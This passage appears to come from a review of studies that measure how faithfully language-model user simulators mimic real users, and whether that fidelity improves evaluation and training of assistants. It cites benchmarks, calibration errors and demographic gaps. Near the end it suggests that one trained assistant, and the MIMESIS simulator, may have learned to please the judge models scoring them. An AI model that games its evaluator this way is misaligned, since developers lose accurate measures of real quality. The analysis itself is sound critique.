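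Counting a fault as detected when any single metric detects it also favours suites with many metrics. If a fault has no effect, each metric still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to detect it. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be about 18 per cent for the new suite, which has eight metrics, and about 7 per cent for VISTA, which has three. Most of the new suite's detections are too clear to be luck, but SWE-Together's detection of lost requirements might be, since its confidence interval (0.001 to 0.035) barely excludes zero.

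The rule also understates how well the existing methods work in combination. A developer who ran SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together would have detected nine of the ten faults.

The results for the tenth, favouritism, were close. The new suite's agent ranking moved away from the real one by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.08. The ranking based on SimulatorArena's ratings moved by 0.03, but its interval just reached zero, so it counts as a miss. The filtering test is better evidence for the new measure, which had an AUROC of 0.99 when all of the favoured agent's sessions were faulty.

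The existing suites were also at a disadvantage because their developers built them for other purposes. Wu and colleagues judge the agent by how often a simulated user corrects it, and they measure the simulator's fidelity separately. The planted-fault test counts fewer corrections as a better simulation, which rewards a user who approves everything. It also counts a higher rating of the assistant as better, whereas Dou and colleagues check whether such ratings agree with human ones. These choices may partly explain why both suites gave higher combined scores to users who accept broken work, but they don't explain why VISTA did too.

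Sim2Real's zero is the least informative. The researchers tested only its index of behaviour, as a single score for a whole population, although the original suite also compares success rates and users' evaluations. The index favoured the normal population in 91 per cent of draws for the changed style and 86 per cent for debugging. With only one noisy score from 100 sessions in each draw, these rates weren't high enough to count as detections.

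### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

Zhou and colleagues then used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 people in 23 languages. Three simulators used the researchers' own profiles with different models. Two followed published methods, from SimulatorArena and the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The sixth, MIMESIS-9B, is a model trained to play users. All scores are out of 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the other three scores.

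| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels, and a good population score was a poor guide to the other two. MIMESIS-9B tied for second in population fidelity but came last at both other levels. Terra best preserved individual users' goals, requirements and style, but its simulated users, taken together, included code in their messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, the real user, a gamer, reported only that an overlay wasn't updating, but Terra's simulated version told the agent which function calls to fix.

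The top simulators' scores differ only slightly, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences. The ranking score depends on only nine agents, which form 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 pairs in the same order as real users and Sonnet 5 put 26, a lead of four pairs. The simulators also run on different models, so we can't tell how much of a score is due to the method. GPT-5 mini with the researchers' profiles, or Sonnet 5 with SimulatorArena's, might have done better than either.

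The requirements score also changed between the two parts of the study. In the planted-fault test, it apparently counted only requirements the simulated user had kept asking for. In the comparison of simulators, it also counts requirements that the finished work happens to meet. A simulated user who forgets a requirement can therefore get full marks if the agent meets it anyway. The planted-fault results don't show how well this second version detects forgotten requirements.

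## Whether a closer match makes a simulator more useful

Distributional metrics test whether simulated people behave like real ones, not whether results obtained with them also hold for real people. Suppose the kettle shop has to choose between a support agent that usually answers well and one that usually answers badly. The table shows how many customers in every 100 complain (invented figures).

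| Customers | Good agent | Bad agent | Both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Reserved simulator | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Random simulator | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The reserved simulator complains half as often as people do, but the shop would still choose the right agent by using it. The random simulator matches the overall complaint rate exactly but doesn't help the shop choose between the agents. If the shop only wanted to know how many complaints to expect in total, the random simulator would be the better choice.

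*Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) treats similarity to users as the goal for a simulator that trains a system, and accurate prediction of the system's performance as the goal for one that evaluates it. In the paper's experiments, making a simulator more similar to users didn't necessarily improve its predictions.

### Simulated customers who make the task easier

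The Sim2Real study by Zhou and colleagues measured both similarity and prediction using τ-bench, a benchmark with 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. 451 people and 31 simulators received the same written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded if it left the company's records in the correct state.

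The study's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these averages the scores for several features, where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* the human one:

Feature score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Most features are averages or rates, so the index mostly doesn't measure how much users differ from one another.

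The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

Calibration error = Σ *w* |*s*_sim − *s*_human|

Here *s* is the agent's success rate at a given level and *w* is that level's share of the tasks. The sixth score compares users' ratings of the agent. The table shows some of the results, including the average of the four behavioural scores.

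| Users | Behaviour | Calibration error | Agreement of ratings | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 91.7 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM | 54.6 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 34.7 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o predicted the agent's success almost as well as a separate group of people did, although its communication style scored only 31.5. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people but predicted success much worse. The index hardly reflects this difference in prediction: calibration errors among the 16 simulators in the main results range from 0.096 to 0.220, which changes the index by only 2 points.

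The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the task easier than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who volunteer information early, stay cooperative and rarely show frustration. That is plausible, but the study didn't test each behaviour's effect on success separately. The agent succeeded less often with all four models trained to play users or sound human than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions, so a simulator that makes the task harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

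GPT-5.1 also rated conversations differently from the human participants. Both rated the same conversations, so differences in behaviour can't explain the disagreement. GPT-5.1's average score for how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. It also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task success. A simulated population could therefore behave exactly like people and still give the shop inflated ratings.

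The benchmark's check is also a poor substitute for people's opinions. People considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, so a simulator that predicts the benchmark's success rate doesn't necessarily predict how many customers will be satisfied.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Fifty tasks are too few to estimate that error precisely, but the test provides no evidence that correcting the most obvious faults improves predictions.

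### Success rates for different groups of people

Predictions can also look accurate on average while failing for some users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the simulated users. The American participants identified themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

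| | Simulated users | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 16.2 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Words per user message | 13.4 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| User messages with a question | 18.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Polite user messages | 39.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Agent's success rate | 50.0% | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| Calibration error, in percentage points | – | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The two groups of Americans are almost identical on all four behavioural averages, yet the agent's success rate was 11 points lower with AAVE speakers. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at about 19 points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. So a simulator could match these averages perfectly and still mispredict success for at least one group. With AAVE speakers, the agent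 more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, and none of the four averages measures what would cause those errors. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated success rate is 50 per cent because the researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from zero to five successes in five simulated runs. Across all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts at the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was zero, and in 39.0 per cent at the level where the simulated rate was 60 per cent. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate success on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones.

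Chance may explain part of the result for hard tasks. A task that succeeds 20 per cent of the time with simulated users has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. Repeating the simulation on the same 18 tasks would show how many of the "impossible" ones failed by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation at the 60 per cent level, because it should move the rate up towards the overall simulated average of about 68 per cent, and the rate instead fell to 39. But that level has only three tasks, so the evidence is weak.

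The researchers then told the simulator to be polite only once or twice per conversation. This reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points and raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points, although both groups are equally polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to another difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the prompt, but a task with a true success rate of 60 per cent would change level in about three out of four repeats even if the prompt stayed the same.

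Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the simulated failures and 24 per cent of the real ones. Real users more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding something. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too little time on helping confused customers.

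### Reproducing people's ratings of assistants

A developer may only need to know which assistant people will prefer. SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues, tests whether a simulator can predict this, using 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then took each person's place with the same assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the result.

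The researchers compared several simulators. The basic one received the task and reasoned before each message. Others also received a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences, writing style or way of interacting, drawn from the original conversation. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings for the basic simulator and the one with the best profile. The middle column uses 27 averages, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document.

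| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 averages | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, basic | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, interaction profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, basic | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Profiles clearly improved the 27 averages, but the basic simulator ranked the nine tutors almost perfectly without them, even though it wrote 90 words per message and people wrote 16. The tutors differed so much in quality that even an unrealistic simulated student could tell them apart. The document assistants were harder to rank because people gave seven of the nine nearly the same average rating, between 8.45 and 8.82.

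The simulator isn't the only reason the correlations are low for single conversations. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42 per cent of cases. The rating model also limits the correlation any simulator can achieve. When GPT-4o rated the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 on the 27 averages, so 0.77 is close to the maximum for this method.

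The improvement from profiles may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose the best of several profiles using the same conversations they used for the final score. The profiles also describe how people expressed emotion and responded to suggestions, which depends partly on how good their assistant was. A profile of an annoyed student can therefore reveal that the tutor was bad, much like the "inherited grudge" fault. Basing the profile on the person's conversation with a different assistant would avoid revealing the tutor's quality.

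In the document task, the basic simulator reached 0.71 when the researchers told it only to keep its messages within the range of lengths the person had used. The full profile gave the same result, which suggests that matching one well-chosen feature can be enough.

### Training assistants with different simulators

The evidence that realism helps is stronger for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, that differed only in the simulated users they practised with. All the simulators were based on Qwen2.5 14B. Some were instructed to act as a user, and one was trained on the user messages in WildChat.

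Suh and colleagues compared the trained assistants with the original one. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, three other models judged each assistant's next reply against a checklist. The researchers also had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at every turn. The table shows how often the trained assistant won, counting each tie as half a win.

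| Simulated users in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with random personas | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People saw no improvement in the assistant trained with ordinary role-play, but they preferred the one trained with the WildChat simulator to the original. They also chose the WildChat-trained assistant over the role-play-trained one 57.3 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both preferences lie above 50 per cent.

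When the WildChat simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, its assistant's win rate on WildBench rose from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. But using newer or larger models for role-play with personas made no significant difference.

The WildChat simulator's advantage may come partly from familiarity with the kinds of request in WildBench, which come from the same source. This objection applies less to the human study, but that study covered only writing, and the two assistants differed most on creative writing in WildBench. They showed no clear difference on mathematics or coding. The researchers also trained only one assistant per simulator, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

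*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit for agents. Its simulator, MIMESIS-9B, was trained on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people had recorded the thoughts behind their messages. It was then trained on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements late or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine simulated users tested, none of which had been used in training.

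These nine users are all language models, and better results with unfamiliar simulators don't guarantee better results with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, the role-play assistant scored 73.0 with a new simulator trained on later WildChat conversations, compared with 61.1 for the original assistant, yet people had no preference between the two. The models that scored the role-play assistant had also judged it during training, so it may have learned to produce responses that those models rate highly.

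MIMESIS also raises the question of whether agents benefit from realistic users or from difficult ones. In its exercises on difficult behaviour, two thirds of the simulated users had one of the 13 behaviours. Phan and colleagues found only 862 instances in the 2,155 real conversations, so at most 40 per cent contained any. Overrepresenting difficult customers may be good practice for an agent, just as pilots practise more engine failures in a flight simulator than they would face in a normal career. A developer using the same simulator to estimate complaint rates would have to correct the proportions.

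### How closely fidelity and usefulness are related

None of these studies correlates simulators' distributional scores with how well the assistants trained on them do with real people. Suh and colleagues come closest, finding that their larger WildChat simulators predicted real users' messages better and also produced better assistants. But they compared only three simulator sizes and tested the assistants on WildBench rather than with people. They leave to future work finding a measure that takes little compute and predicts a simulator's value in training.

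For evaluation, the table gives rough estimates in the form of rank correlations calculated from the studies' published scores. Positive values mean that simulators more similar to people also tend to be more useful.

| Source | Similarity to people | Usefulness | Simulators | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Four behavioural scores | Low calibration error | 16 | 0.49 |
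| Phan and colleagues | The same four scores | Low calibration error | 12 | 0.52 |
| Dou and colleagues, tutoring | Interaction style | Agreement with human ratings | 11 | 0.56 |
| Dou and colleagues, tutoring | Hard to tell from people | Agreement with human ratings | 11 | 0.25 |
| Dou and colleagues, documents | Interaction style | Agreement with human ratings | 11 | 0.33 |
| Dou and colleagues, documents | Hard to tell from people | Agreement with human ratings | 11 | 0.69 |

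All six correlations are positive, but with so few simulators most of them could be due to chance. In the Sim2Real study, the correlation is 0.49 across all 16 simulators but only 0.16 without the four specialised models, which mostly do badly on both similarity and prediction. Similarity seems to help identify a poor simulator, but it is little help in finding the best predictor among several decent ones, which is where developers need it most. The similarity measures also use averages or a model's judgement rather than comparing whole distributions, so a better metric might correlate more strongly.

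In the comparison on 351 real sessions, no one simulator was best at ranking agents, matching the population and matching individuals, which also suggests that developers should test usefulness directly. Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by the assistant trained with it. This measures what developers care about, but it requires training an assistant and recruiting people for every simulator, and a poor result doesn't show what to fix. Distributional metrics take less work and can reveal specific faults, such as simulated customers who never complain. For evaluation, Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

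### Training on the metric

Any link between similarity and usefulness can disappear once developers train a simulator to score well on the metric. Suppose the shop trains its reserved simulator to match the overall complaint rate. The easiest way is to add complaints at random, which turns it into the random simulator. Its total variation distance falls from 0.15 to 0, but its complaints no longer distinguish the good agent from the bad one. Chopra and colleagues found a similar problem with personas they optimised against a classifier, which fooled the classifier but matched people poorly on a separate measure.

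MIMESIS's score is harder to interpret because the model was trained and tested on similar tasks with the same judge. Phan and colleagues trained it on 23 tasks from SOUL, a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, with GPT-5.5 judging its answers. They then evaluated it on SOUL's 23 datasets, again using GPT-5.5 where a judge was needed. MIMESIS-9B scored 65.7, compared with 64.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 50.5 for the model it was built from. Even if all the test questions were new, MIMESIS had practised the same kinds of task and learned what this judge rewards. Its high score shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that MIMESIS is generally more realistic than Claude. SimulatorArena is not a fully independent check either, because SOUL includes tasks based on it.

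The results on τ-bench should be more informative, since it isn't among the SOUL tasks. MIMESIS-9B had a calibration error of 0.069 there, the lowest of the 12 simulators and lower than the 0.081 between groups of people. But the human figures are identical to those in the Sim2Real study, where people talked to GPT-5.2, while Phan and colleagues describe an agent based on GPT-5.5. If the simulated users did talk to a stronger agent, a simulator that makes tasks too hard could match the human success rate by accident. On the 351 real sessions, which other researchers chose, MIMESIS-9B came last overall.

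Zhou and colleagues advise developers to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluate it with different people and tasks. This shows whether the simulator has merely memorised its training data, but not what the metric fails to measure. The random simulator, for example, would match new customers' complaint rate just as well. The shop therefore also needs a test that wasn't used in training, such as whether the simulator picks the same agent as real customers do.
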